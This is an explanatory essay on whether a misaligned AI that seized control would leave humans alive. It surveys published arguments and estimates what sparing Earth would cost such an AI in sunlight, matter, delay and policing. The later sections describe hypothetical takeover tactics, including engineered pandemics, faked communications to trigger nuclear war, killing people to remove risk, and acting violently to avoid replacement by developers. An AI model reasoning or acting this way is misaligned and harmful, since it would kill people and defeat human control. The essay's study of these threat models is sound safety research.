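# Would a misaligned AI that takes over the universe leave humanity alive on Earth?

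## The scenario and how the argument over it began

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about what would happen to people if an AI with the wrong goals took control of the world. The best-known answer is that everyone would die. A competing answer is that the AI might use the rest of the universe for its own goals but leave humans alive on Earth, because sparing them would take almost none of its resources. Researchers have argued about this for several years, mostly in blog posts and comments.

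In rough outline, the scenario begins with a company training an AI system that is better than any human at research, engineering and strategy, but whose goals turn out to differ from the ones the company intended. The system and its copies take control of the world's computers, factories and weapons, and no human institution can take them back. The AI then builds factories that make more factories, puts collectors around the Sun to capture its light (a complete shell of them is called a Dyson sphere), and sends probes to other stars to start the same work there. Over billions of years, the process spreads through other galaxies. Meanwhile, people go on living on or near Earth. They have families, towns and some form of politics, but no say over anything outside the area the AI has left them.

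David Matolcsi's LessWrong post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) gives one of the more detailed accounts of how an AI takeover could go tolerably well. Matolcsi hopes that the AI would stop anyone from building a rival AI and rewrite its own code so that it will never harm humans. It would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years and could use everything else for itself. It would intervene only as much as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out with some new technology.

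### The basic terms

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from its developers' intentions badly enough that it acts against them. A chatbot that only gets facts wrong is not misaligned in this sense. In a takeover, misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over civilisation. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research excludes three cases in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The first is AIs that some group of humans controls, such as a dictator's obedient AI. The second is AIs that acquire their power by paying humans for it and largely keep their side of the deal. The third is futures in which digital copies of human minds hold an appreciable share of the power.

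A very intelligent system could still want something worthless. Intelligence in this literature means skill at finding actions that bring about a given result, and that skill can serve almost any result. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, searches for positions in which it wins. If the way it scores positions were reversed, the same search would steer just as effectively toward losing. The orthogonality thesis is the general claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go together with nearly any final goal. The thesis leaves open which goals training will produce, and some training methods may make kind ones likely. It implies only that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee that an AI will work out that it ought to be good to us.

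Most goals are easier to achieve with more matter and energy. An AI that wants to prove theorems can use more computers, and one that wants to go on existing can use more defences and spare copies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best-known pessimist in the field, thinks it is very hard to keep an AI from wanting more resources by giving it modest aims. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he argues that an AI with a hundred unrelated desires would still want all of the Sun's energy if a little more always helped with one of them. A lazy AI might build a tireless servant, since that could be the easiest way to get things done. He again uses the chess engine Stockfish as an example. It has nothing like passion, but it fights for every pawn because keeping pawns is part of searching well for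 wins.

There are exceptions. Matolcsi considers AIs that care only about their own survival, about protecting their reward signal (the score that training taught them to pursue), or about some enormous but finite task, and such AIs would gain very little from one more planet. Greenblatt allows that some AIs might dislike change and not want a fast industrial expansion. But he adds that if several AIs shared power, one or two that wanted to expand would be enough to start it, unless the others coordinated with them or fought them.

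The stock example of an AI without any such limit is the paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nobody expects an AI to have this exact goal, but it illustrates a goal that is worthless to humans and can never be fully satisfied. Twice the steel makes twice the paperclips, so twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much to the AI, which is called linear value. Much of what people want has diminishing returns instead. A second house, for example, adds less to a life than the first one did. Whether an AI's values are closer to linear or to diminishing returns affects how much it gives up by leaving a planet alone.

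The last term, the reachable universe or "cosmic endowment", means all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to. It is limited because space is expanding, and beyond a certain distance galaxies recede too fast for anything launched from here to catch them. Alien civilisations may also have claimed some of what lies within that distance. The rest probably still contains billions of galaxies, and the argument about sparing humanity concerns at most one planet in one of them.

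### What sparing could look like

Sparing humanity means that, after a takeover, the AI leaves currently living humans, or successors they would willingly accept, alive with a tiny share of the resources. Under this definition, the lives of those spared could differ greatly from one outcome to another.

In the most generous version, people get a star system of their own to develop as they like. Some optimists have suggested a few stars, or even galaxies. In a less generous version, people keep only Earth, and the AI puts its industry elsewhere. Greenblatt notes that an AI with an extremely weak motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping the people in a shelter. It would take even fewer resources to scan everyone's brain and run the scans as software, known as uploads. Storing the scans without running them would take the fewest. The stored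 people would then remain inactive unless someone, not necessarily the AI, later decided to run them. Yudkowsky remarked in a comment under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that he sometimes mentions the possibility of people "being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later".

An AI could also spare some people and not others. Matolcsi wants a future human civilisation to reward AIs that behave well, and he has proposed different rewards for different outcomes. He would give ten planets to an AI that left humanity alone, less an amount proportional to the number of people it killed on the way to power. He would give two planets to an AI that let a remnant population live permanently in freedom. He would also give two if the AI killed everyone physically but ran them all as uploads, provided the uploads turned out to have experiences like those of the originals.

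People who agree about the facts can still disagree about whether the forms of survival that use the fewest resources, such as uploading, count as survival at all. Greenblatt counts an upload as alive if the person consented or would consent on reflection. He counts it as a death if the person was uploaded by force and would never have accepted it, or if someone's brain was rewired without informed consent in a way that left them with wildly different preferences. He uses "extinction" to mean that every human is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. It would not be extinction if humanity chose, with full information, to die out or to turn itself into something else. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, draws the line differently. He has said that most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them, and would use the word "death" for a future in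 which industry destroys their bodies and something runs a backup afterwards. Soares predicts that everyone will die and Greenblatt thinks it unlikely, and part of that gap comes from how they use the word, though a good deal of it is substantive.

### A short history

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote the pessimists' most quoted line, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". On this view, the AI would kill people without malice, because they are in its way or useful as material and it has no reason to spare them.

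One of the hopeful ideas goes back slightly further, to 2007, when Rolf Nelson suggested on the SL4 message board that simulations might give an AI a reason to leave people alive. Matolcsi, who traced the idea's history, knows of no earlier mention. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly describes it as anthropic capture, in which an AI behaves well because it suspects that it is inside a simulation whose makers reward good behaviour. In 2022 Soares wrote a long post against hopes of this kind. He mainly argued that an AI does not hand over resources out of a general spirit of cooperation, and that somebody would have to give it something in return.

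In January 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published an essay called "We don't trade with ants", named after a common retort to the suggestion that a superior AI might trade with humans. Grace (2023) argued that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, and that humans don't hire them because the two species cannot communicate, whereas an AI could talk to humans perfectly well. She granted that AI systems would probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, while humans still cannot do many of the things that ants can. Soares replied, partly to her, that an AI with no interest in people would have uses for the sunlight and living matter they depend on, and a motive to stop them from building a second superintelligence.

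Soares then published *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, on whether an AI would automatically share the human wish for other kinds of minds to flourish. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, replied in the comments. He did not dispute the title's narrow claim, but he objected to what he saw as an underlying assumption, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for trivial gains. The two men argued at length about whether AIs would have at least a slight kindness toward weaker beings. Christiano also worried about the candour of the pessimists' public message. He wrote in the same thread that he objected to the message because it was wrong, not because it was too alarming, since a 50% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone is practically as frightening as a 95% chance. Soares partly agreed. He accepted that it might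 mislead people to leave out even the possibility that something would store them and revive them later, and he considered adding footnotes.

The debate revived in September 2024. On the 23rd, MIRI's blog published Yudkowsky's essay about the Sun, which he had first posted on Twitter. Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, commonly claim that the solar system is so big that superintelligences will have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky replied that the size doesn't help if the AI has no wish to help, just as Bernard Arnault won't send you $77 even though he has $170 billion. Many readers took the analogy more broadly than he meant it. He said that he was refuting one step of one argument, and that the reasons why nobody could make an AI care about people were a separate and longer matter. An opponent who thinks that the AI *would* care a little can therefore accept the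 Arnault point. Matolcsi's post, part of the same revival, tried to put the older idea about simulations in the form that Soares had not answered.

A year later the question reached a general audience when Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. Soares summarized the argument on the Clearer Thinking podcast, saying that if AIs do not care about you at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, you tend to die as a side effect. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, lists the questions the book addresses, including why an AI would not just leave us alone in such a big universe. Another page on the site, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, begins with the answer "Not in the way that matters." Greenblatt published his notes that same month. He had first drafted them to explain to someone more optimistic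 why he expected so many deaths, then found that they were also relevant to the book, which was more pessimistic than he was.

### Who holds what

Yudkowsky holds that superintelligences that do not care about people will not spare them even a little sunlight, and that no available technique can make them care. Soares agrees, and the main exception he allows is that distant aliens might one day buy copies of the dead. Christiano puts the probability that a takeover kills billions at about 50%, and thinks it quite plausible that an AI would be slightly kind. Carl Shulman, another longtime researcher in the field, sides with Christiano. If misaligned AIs take over, Greenblatt expects about half of living people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about one in four. Matolcsi believes that most AIs would have good reason to leave Earth alone, because they might be in a simulation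 and be rewarded from outside it for doing so. Grace makes the more limited claim that humans may not become useless to AIs as easily as the comparison with ants suggests.

None of them offers survival as a reason to accept a takeover. Christiano calls handing over control a serious and irreversible decision, and likely a mistake even if billions do not die. Greenblatt doubts that moving from a 90% chance of extinction to a 10% chance should much change what anyone does about AI.

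Their disagreement comes down to three questions. Why would an AI that does not share human goals spare people at all, if doing so would set back its own goals even slightly? How likely is it to spare them, counting the ways they might die anyway? And how valuable would such a future be? Matolcsi, who would gladly give up planets to save Earth, concedes that if value grows in proportion to resources, then keeping Earth and losing the rest of the reachable universe is still "a huge tragedy". Some philosophers would call a loss on that scale an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

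## What it would cost an AI to keep humans alive

Yudkowsky and his opponents agree that a superintelligence would give up only a very small share of what it could have by sparing Earth, and several of them have tried to estimate that share. The AI would forgo the sunlight that Earth receives and the matter in the planet, lose time by expanding more carefully, and spend effort keeping humans from building a rival AI. The lost time is probably by far the largest loss. The total loss is best measured as a share of everything the AI could ever obtain, because an AI that values resources linearly loses that same share of what it cares about. Whether so small a share would matter to the AI depends on its goals.

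### Sunlight

Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun shines equally in every direction, so at Earth's distance d, its light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth has radius R and blocks as much light as a flat disc of area πR². Its share is therefore πR²/(4πd²), or R²/(4d²), where R = 6,371 km and d = 149.6 million km.

Yudkowsky's essay about the Sun gives almost the same figure, 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, for the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. He got it from OpenAI's o1 model and checked its rough size in a footnote. In his comparison with Bernard Arnault, $77 is the same share of Arnault's $170 billion. If an AI left a hole in its Dyson sphere for Earth, a job that needed the Sun's whole output for a year would take about 0.014 seconds longer.

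The sunlight reaching Earth is part of one star's output, and the AI could have many stars. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that Earth receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and that all the stars a spacefaring civilisation could reach emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Earth's share of that total is therefore about 5 × 10⁻³⁰.

Human bodies need far less power than Earth receives from the sun. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would power everyone. That is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight falling on Earth. Growing the food would take perhaps a hundred times more, since crops store only around 1% of the light that reaches them, but that is still a small fraction of Earth's sunlight.

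An AI might also want the Sun as raw material. It could then light Earth with lamps, which would need about as much power as the hole in the shell around the Sun lets through. Or it could leave the Sun intact, giving up one star's worth of material.

### Matter

Earth's mass, about 6 × 10²⁴ kg, is a tiny fraction of what the AI could reach. Ord estimates that the reachable region holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, with a total mass of around 10⁵³ kg, counting energy as its equivalent mass. About 69% of this is dark energy, the unknown form of energy that drives the expansion of space. Most of the rest is matter, but 98% of that matter is dark matter or very thin gas between galaxies, which perhaps no technology could use. If the AI could use only the other 2%, Earth would be about one part in 10²⁶ of its material. If it could use all the matter, Earth's share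 would be about fifty times smaller.

Much more generous gifts would also be small by this measure. A whole star system is one part in 10²¹ or less, and an average galaxy is one part in 20 billion.

At first, though, Earth would be a large part of what the AI had. It has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, and all of the factories are on it. Giving up most of Earth would mainly delay the AI. If doing so halved the base from which its industry grew, and that industry doubled every month, the AI would stay one doubling behind and reach each later stage about a month late.

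### Delay

Greenblatt and Christiano both think the main drawback for an AI of keeping humans alive would be delay. Matolcsi says the fastest way to start expanding into space might be to turn all of Earth into a factory for probes, which would probably make it uninhabitable. Christiano thinks rapid industry wrecking Earth's climate is a much more important danger to people than a Dyson sphere, and a more plausible one.

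Waste heat from the AI's industry would be enough on its own to kill everyone on Earth's surface. Ord puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts. Industry that used 10,000 times as much would give off about as much heat as Earth now absorbs from the Sun, and would warm the planet by around 50°C before any knock-on effects. Since 10,000 is a little over 13 doublings, industry that started at humanity's present power use and doubled every month would reach that level in just over a year. To keep people alive on the surface, the AI would have to move its growth to Mars or open space well before then, or slow that growth.

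Nobody has calculated how long this would delay an AI. Christiano guessed that it would be more like a month than a year, though he called the question complicated. He said the views common at MIRI, that an AI's abilities would grow extremely fast, imply a delay of hours or days, but he finds those views implausible. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

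Even a short delay permanently reduces how much of the universe anything launched from Earth could reach, because the universe's expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together, but the gaps between groups of galaxies keep widening.

Cosmologists call this limit the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines it as the distance that light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Only a universe whose expansion accelerates has one. Most galaxies in long-exposure pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. We see light that left them long ago, but nothing we send now can reach them.

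Ord calculates that the horizon is now 16.5 billion light-years away and moves about one light-year closer every year relative to the galaxies. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the outermost light-year of a sphere with a radius of r light-years holds about 3/r of its volume. With a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, about one part in 5.5 billion of the volume is lost each year, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. He estimates that the sphere contains 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion. Using the unrounded figures, an average of about three galaxies go out of reach every year, though gravitationally bound groups cross the horizon together.

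The AI would then lose about one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy, if it were delayed by a month, and about half of one trillionth if it were delayed by a day.

Slower probes hardly change these shares. With probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, the AI could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but each year of waiting would put nearly the same fraction of it out of reach. Ord finds that this holds for any speed above about 2% of the speed of light.

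In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that losing three galaxies a year isn't much of a reason to hurry, because the relative loss is what matters, and it is "actually rather slow". Waiting a million years would lose only about one part in 5,000 of the reachable galaxies. A year of waiting would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster, or the whole project more likely to succeed, by one part in 5 billion. Ord was writing about humanity, but the arithmetic is the same for an AI.

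Matolcsi similarly argues that sparing people might cause no extra delay at all. A careful AI would want to be sure its successors shared its goals before it sent probes to places where it could no longer control them. If that took a year, it could spend the year building industry on Mars and would lose no time by leaving Earth habitable. This is plausible, but it works only if checking its successors' goals takes the AI longer than building the industry on Mars.

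Waiting also wastes starlight, because stars burn whether or not anyone collects their light. A year is about one ten-billionth of the life of a star like the Sun, so for an AI that could use only starlight, this loss would be about as large as the loss of galaxies. The wasted starlight may matter much less to an AI with better technology. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can give off 5.7% of its mass as energy.

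An AI that delays could lose more if alien civilisations are expanding towards us, because each year they would take space that it could have had. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since if they were more common than that, one would already have taken Earth. He concludes that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the space it could have had, which is fifty times Ord's figure. This bound is rough, since the 3/r rule would give about one part in 30 million if aliens surrounded the AI at exactly that distance.

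The share rises in this case because the total is much smaller. A sphere with a radius of 100 million light-years contains only about 4,000 galaxies at the density Ord uses, and the AI would lose a tiny fraction of one galaxy by waiting a year. An AI that cared about the absolute number of stars would lose fewer by waiting in this case than in an empty universe.

No one has seen such a civilisation. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, found that almost any plausible sighting would mean some limit on our own future expansion. But the lack of sightings is only weak evidence that none are coming. Ord shows that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light becomes visible from Earth only once it has come halfway here, and a faster one would give even less warning.

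Ord's figures also depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. Current measurements fit this well, but the nature of dark energy is unsettled. If the acceleration stopped for good, there would be no event horizon, and waiting would not put any galaxy permanently out of reach.

### Guarding against a rival AI

Surviving humans might build another superintelligence that could compete with the first. Soares raises this worry in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, his reply to Grace. He thinks taking people apart for materials would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt, since they would try to evade the monitoring.

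Shulman replied in the comments that permanent policing would still take few resources. The AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and the guards could also look after the humans' habitat and run its technical systems. He thinks this would take little energy compared with what people's bodies use, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The AI would only need more copies of the software and robots it already used everywhere else. Ten guards per person, each drawing a kilowatt, would use 80 trillion watts, less than one part in 2,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

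Soares and Shulman could both be right. Killing everyone might be easier than guarding them, and guarding them might still take almost none of the AI's resources. But the resources needed for guarding don't account for the chance that the guards fail. For an AI whose values are linear in resources, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad as certainly losing a billionth, which is how much a five-year delay would lose by Ord's figures. The AI could ignore the risk only if it were extremely small.

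Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep humans alive using much less than a trillionth of its resources, with much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from them. The amount the AI could lose to a new rival on Earth would also shrink with time, because the rival could not catch probes that were already far away and travelling close to the speed of light. Humans would pose the greatest danger to the AI around the time of the takeover, when its control was still incomplete.

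### Earth, shelters or uploads

The share of its resources an AI would need to keep humans alive depends on what it preserves. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. He estimates about a trillionth for keeping humans as uploads and considers it plausible that the true figure is lower. He ranks shelters between the two without giving a number, and he warns that his notes are low-effort and the topic very speculative. Christiano guesses that an AI could get between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans.

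These shares are easier to judge as lengths of time. At Ord's rate of loss, a billionth is about five years of delay and a trillionth is a little under two days. A one-month delay, which Christiano considers more likely than a year, would mean a loss of about 17 trillionths, well inside his range. The bounds are less safe if aliens are close. At Matolcsi's rate, a year's delay would lose ten billionths, ten times what Greenblatt allows for preserving all of Earth.

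Giving each of 8 billion people a thousand tonnes of shelter would take only about a billionth of Earth's mass. Building the shelters and moving everyone in before industry ruined the surface would be harder. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay objected that once an AI starts to take Earth apart, air and food are no longer freely available and take a lot of resources to produce. An AI that cared only enough to leave people where they were might not care enough to evacuate them. This is a good objection if the AI has almost no interest in people, though the evacuation would still use a minute share of its eventual resources.

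Running humans as uploads would probably take even fewer resources. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so if the emulations were as efficient as brains, 8 billion of them would need 160 billion watts, less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The time and equipment needed to scan everyone would then have to make up most of Greenblatt's trillionth.

The shares for sunlight and matter are calculated from measured quantities, although the number of stars within reach is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. The rate at which galaxies move out of reach during a delay is also calculated. The length of the delay, the resources needed for policing and the overall bounds are guesses.

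| What the AI gives up | Share of everything within reach | In absolute terms | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | One part in 2.2 billion of one star's light | Calculation |
| Earth's matter | About 10⁻²⁶ or less | One planet | Calculation from uncertain totals |
| A whole star system | 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻²³ | One star | Calculation from uncertain totals |
| One month of delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | About a quarter of a galaxy | Ord's rate; the month is a guess |
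| One year of delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 3 galaxies | Ord's rate; the year is a guess |
| One year of delay, with aliens expanding towards us | Up to about 10⁻⁸ | Far less than one galaxy, out of a much smaller total | Matolcsi's rough bound |
| Policing humans | Under 10⁻¹² | Less than a fiftieth of a galaxy | Guess by Shulman and Christiano |
| Keeping Earth intact, all costs | Under 10⁻⁹ | Fewer than 20 galaxies | Guess by Greenblatt |
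| Keeping bodies in shelters | Between the costs of Earth and uploads | No estimate | Guess by Greenblatt |
| Keeping uploads | About 10⁻¹², perhaps less | About a fiftieth of a galaxy | Guess by Greenblatt |
| Not killing humans, all costs | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ | A fiftieth of a galaxy to 20 galaxies | Guess by Christiano |

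## How people could die even though sparing them is cheap

Sparing people would take so little from an AI that even a faint wish to keep them alive might be enough. But the AI might lack even that wish, and a takeover could kill people in some ways that have little to do with how many galaxies the AI ends up with. Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes give three causes of death: AIs may kill people to gain or keep power, their industry may make Earth uninhabitable, or they may want something done to people that amounts to killing them. Christiano, commenting under Soares's reply to Grace, gives an overlapping list and ranks war between AIs as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

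A stronger motive to spare people would prevent more of these deaths. Greenblatt calls a motive extremely small if the AI would give up between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, and large if it would give up more than a thousandth. At Ord's rate of loss, an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources would accept about five years of delay.

### Industry with no use for people

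Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* considers an AI that is completely indifferent to all life, including humans. He says, from memory and without having checked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight over the same area. To the objection that this is tiny compared with the energy in the rest of the universe, he replies that the AI can kill everyone without harvesting the biosphere, because Earth freezes once the AI encloses the Sun or takes it apart. The AI can also harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as it gets more energy out of living things than it uses to extract it.

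A common objection is that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them. Cows have lasted partly because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful than a cow. An AI that could do this with people would have no reason to keep them unless it liked having them around. *The problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject from MIRI, claims more broadly that most world states a superintelligence might aim for are incompatible with human life.

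The biosphere's energy is the weakest part of this argument. Even on Soares's figure, burning the whole biosphere would yield only about as much energy as it receives from the Sun in ten days, and Christiano calls the gain a rounding error. Enclosing the Sun would kill everyone, but it is a huge project, and heat from industry on Earth could kill everyone sooner.

Machines eventually turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) treats this as a limit on any technological species whose energy use keeps growing exponentially, because the warming first damages the biosphere and eventually removes liquid water. A planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and its temperature is steady when it radiates as much as it takes in. Each square metre radiates a power of σT⁴, where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴, and T is the effective temperature,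 the temperature at which a perfect radiator would give off the same power.

Earth absorbs about 239 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012, *The Runaway Greenhouse*). Setting σT⁴ equal to 239 gives an effective temperature, T, of 255 K. If industry releases as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, σT⁴ has to double, so T rises by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, to 303 K. The surface is warmer, at about 289 K today, because greenhouse gases trap heat near the ground. Adding the same 48 degrees would bring the average surface temperature to about 64°C.

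But the surface would not settle at that temperature, because water vapour limits how much heat the planet can lose. A warmer sea puts more vapour into the air, and vapour blocks outgoing heat. With enough vapour, heat escapes only from a layer high in the atmosphere, whose temperature no longer depends on the temperature of the ground. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, estimate that such an atmosphere can radiate at most about 282 W/m². *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites two other models that give 276 and 293 W/m². A planet absorbing 478 W/m², twice what Earth absorbs now, would take in more heat than it could radiate and keep warming. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that the warming would stop only at around 1,400 K, after the whole ocean had evaporated and all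 life had died.

These models deal with sunlight, but heat released on the planet has the same effect. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) studies planets that are heated from the inside by tides. It adds this internal heat to the absorbed sunlight and finds that the total can cross the limit even when sunlight alone would not.

The oceans would therefore be in danger well before industrial heat matched sunlight. The gap between 239 and 282 W/m² is 43 W/m², or about 22,000 trillion watts over the whole planet. That is about 1,100 times humanity's present power use of about 20 trillion watts (Ord gives a lower figure of 12 trillion). In Leconte's three-dimensional climate model, dry air over the subtropics lets out more heat than the simple limit allows, but a runaway still begins when incoming sunlight rises from 341 to about 375 W/m². An extra 34 W/m² of heat would be about 900 times present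 power use. Industry that started at today's level and doubled every month would reach either figure within a year. Human energy use has grown far more slowly. UC San Diego Today reports an extrapolation by the physicist Tom Murphy, which he did not mean as a prediction, in which energy use keeps growing at its historical rate and waste heat brings Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

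Evaporating the oceans would take roughly 4 × 10²⁷ joules. If industry produced as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, the planet would retain about 10¹⁷ watts, and the last water would evaporate after more than a thousand years. With a thousand times as much industrial heat, it would take about a year. People would die much sooner in either case. Even at the lower output, the top hundred metres of the sea could warm by more than 10°C in a year. The AI would have reasons to stop before the surface got hot enough to ruin its machines, but electronics can work at temperatures that would kill anyone outdoors.

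A slight motive to spare people would be enough to prevent these deaths, since saving them would delay the AI only briefly. Greenblatt suggests that the AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, move everyone into them, and then carry on expanding. If the environment became deadly before everyone was inside, it could pause. It would have to start early, since at that rate of growth the surface might stay habitable for only about a year.

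### Killing to win

A slight motive to spare people protects them much less during the takeover than after it, because an AI that fails may lose everything. Suppose its values are linear in resources and it would give up a billionth of its resources to spare humanity. It would then kill everyone if that improved its chance of success by more than one in a billion. It would have to care ten million times as much to spare them when killing them made success 1% more likely.

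Weaker AIs have more to gain from killing people. One commenter under Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and a competing AI. Once it had enough robots to manage without people, the commenter argued, releasing an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Christiano adds that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out its threats, or might only be able to make sure humans were harmless by killing them. An AI so far ahead that it is nearly certain to win gains almost nothing from killing people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI with a strong enough advantage over humanity, including over any danger humanity might pose later, would need few resources to ensure humanity's survival.

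Greenblatt doubts that even a weaker AI would need to kill most people. He says human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for coup leaders. Other commenters replied that coup leaders want a population to rule and have to worry about sanctions, neither of which applies to an AI. Greenblatt answered that regimes living off mineral wealth need very few of their citizens.

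He also argues, without relying on coups, that an AI that gains power gradually has little to gain from mass killing at any stage. Early on, it could provoke a response the AI couldn't withstand, and by the end the AI has already won. He cites *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from 2025, in which he thinks killing most people at the end made almost no difference to the AI's chances. This seems the better argument, but it only works if the AI has time. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month, or another AI to take over first, may choose a more violent plan because it can't wait for the safer one.

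Early AIs would also need people. AI Impacts notes that humans operate the power plants that today's AI systems run on, so an AI that killed everyone now would probably doom itself. Greenblatt adds that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies during a transition. Both reasons weaken as robots take over people's work. An AI could also protect the people it needed and kill others.

Failed takeover attempts can also kill people. An AI might release a pandemic to weaken governments and still lose. Greenblatt thinks that having many rogue AIs in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death, even if most would not. Another commenter worried that an AI might fake official communications to start a nuclear war. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill under a quarter of humanity, and he saw no strong argument that the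 nuclear winter afterwards would kill far more. He also notes that some precautions, possibly including better defences against pandemics, could save many lives even if they did not prevent an eventual AI takeover.

### War between AIs

Suppose two equally powerful AIs share control of the world and each doubles its industry every month. If one stops for three days to move people out of danger, it falls a tenth of a doubling behind and has about 7% less industry than its rival. If both waited three days, together they would lose less than two trillionths of everything within reach. But if only one waits and they then go to war, the 7% gap could make it lose the war and everything it hoped to gain.

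Christiano thinks conflict is so dangerous because a few days hardly matter to AIs as a whole but can greatly change how much any one of them gets. An AI at war might also take land, power or materials that people depend on, even if it would have left these resources alone in peacetime.

Two competing AIs could both want to spare people and still kill them, because neither could safely hold back unless the other did. If they could agree to wait and check that neither was cheating, a slight motive to spare people would again be enough to save them. Greenblatt therefore counts this as a danger only if the AIs cannot coordinate and keeping people alive would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources.

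Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could easily get far enough ahead to end any conflict quickly. If he is right, wars between AIs are less of a danger to people, and the winner would have less need to kill people during its takeover. The main danger would then be an AI that doesn't care about people. Christiano expects a slower and more evenly matched contest, in which the AIs have more reason to kill people whether they care about them or not.

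### AIs that will not wait

The low estimates of what an AI would lose through a delay assume that it doesn't mind getting its resources later. An impatient AI values things less the longer it has to wait. If it discounts the future at a rate r per year, a delay of t years loses it about r × t of the total value of its plans. At 1% a year, a month's delay loses it about one part in 1,200, which is some 800,000 times the billionth that an AI with a slight motive to spare people would give up. An impatient AI would also get almost nothing from galaxies that take millions of years to reach, so Earth would be a much larger part of what it wanted.

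Greenblatt says a slight motive to spare people might not be enough if the AI loses much more than a millionth of the value it expects by waiting a month. A discount rate of about 0.001% a year makes a month's delay lose about that much. But he notes that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. If an AI values a reward half as much for each year it has to wait, a takeover that takes five years is worth 1/32 as much to it as an immediate one. Such an AI might well prefer a deal in which humans gave it something now.

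This is a good reason not to worry much about extremely impatient AIs, but it does little to rule out mildly impatient ones. An AI that discounts at 1% a year loses only about 5% of the value by spending five years on a takeover, so it has almost as much reason to attempt one as a fully patient AI would. After the takeover, it would wait even a month for people to reach safety only if its motive to spare them were close to what Greenblatt calls large.

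### Goals that are bad for people

Christiano argues that killing or sparing people makes so little difference to an AI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more. He suggests that an AI might just not like humans very much, or might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

Greenblatt thinks AIs could end up with goals about humans because humans feature heavily in their training. Even goals that aren't hostile could lead an AI to kill people. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a hypothetical AI that values a very unusual kind of symmetry and finds humans amazing examples of it. The people alive today are not the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI could do better by replacing them. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's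 brain to make them highly approving of the AI, which he counts as death.

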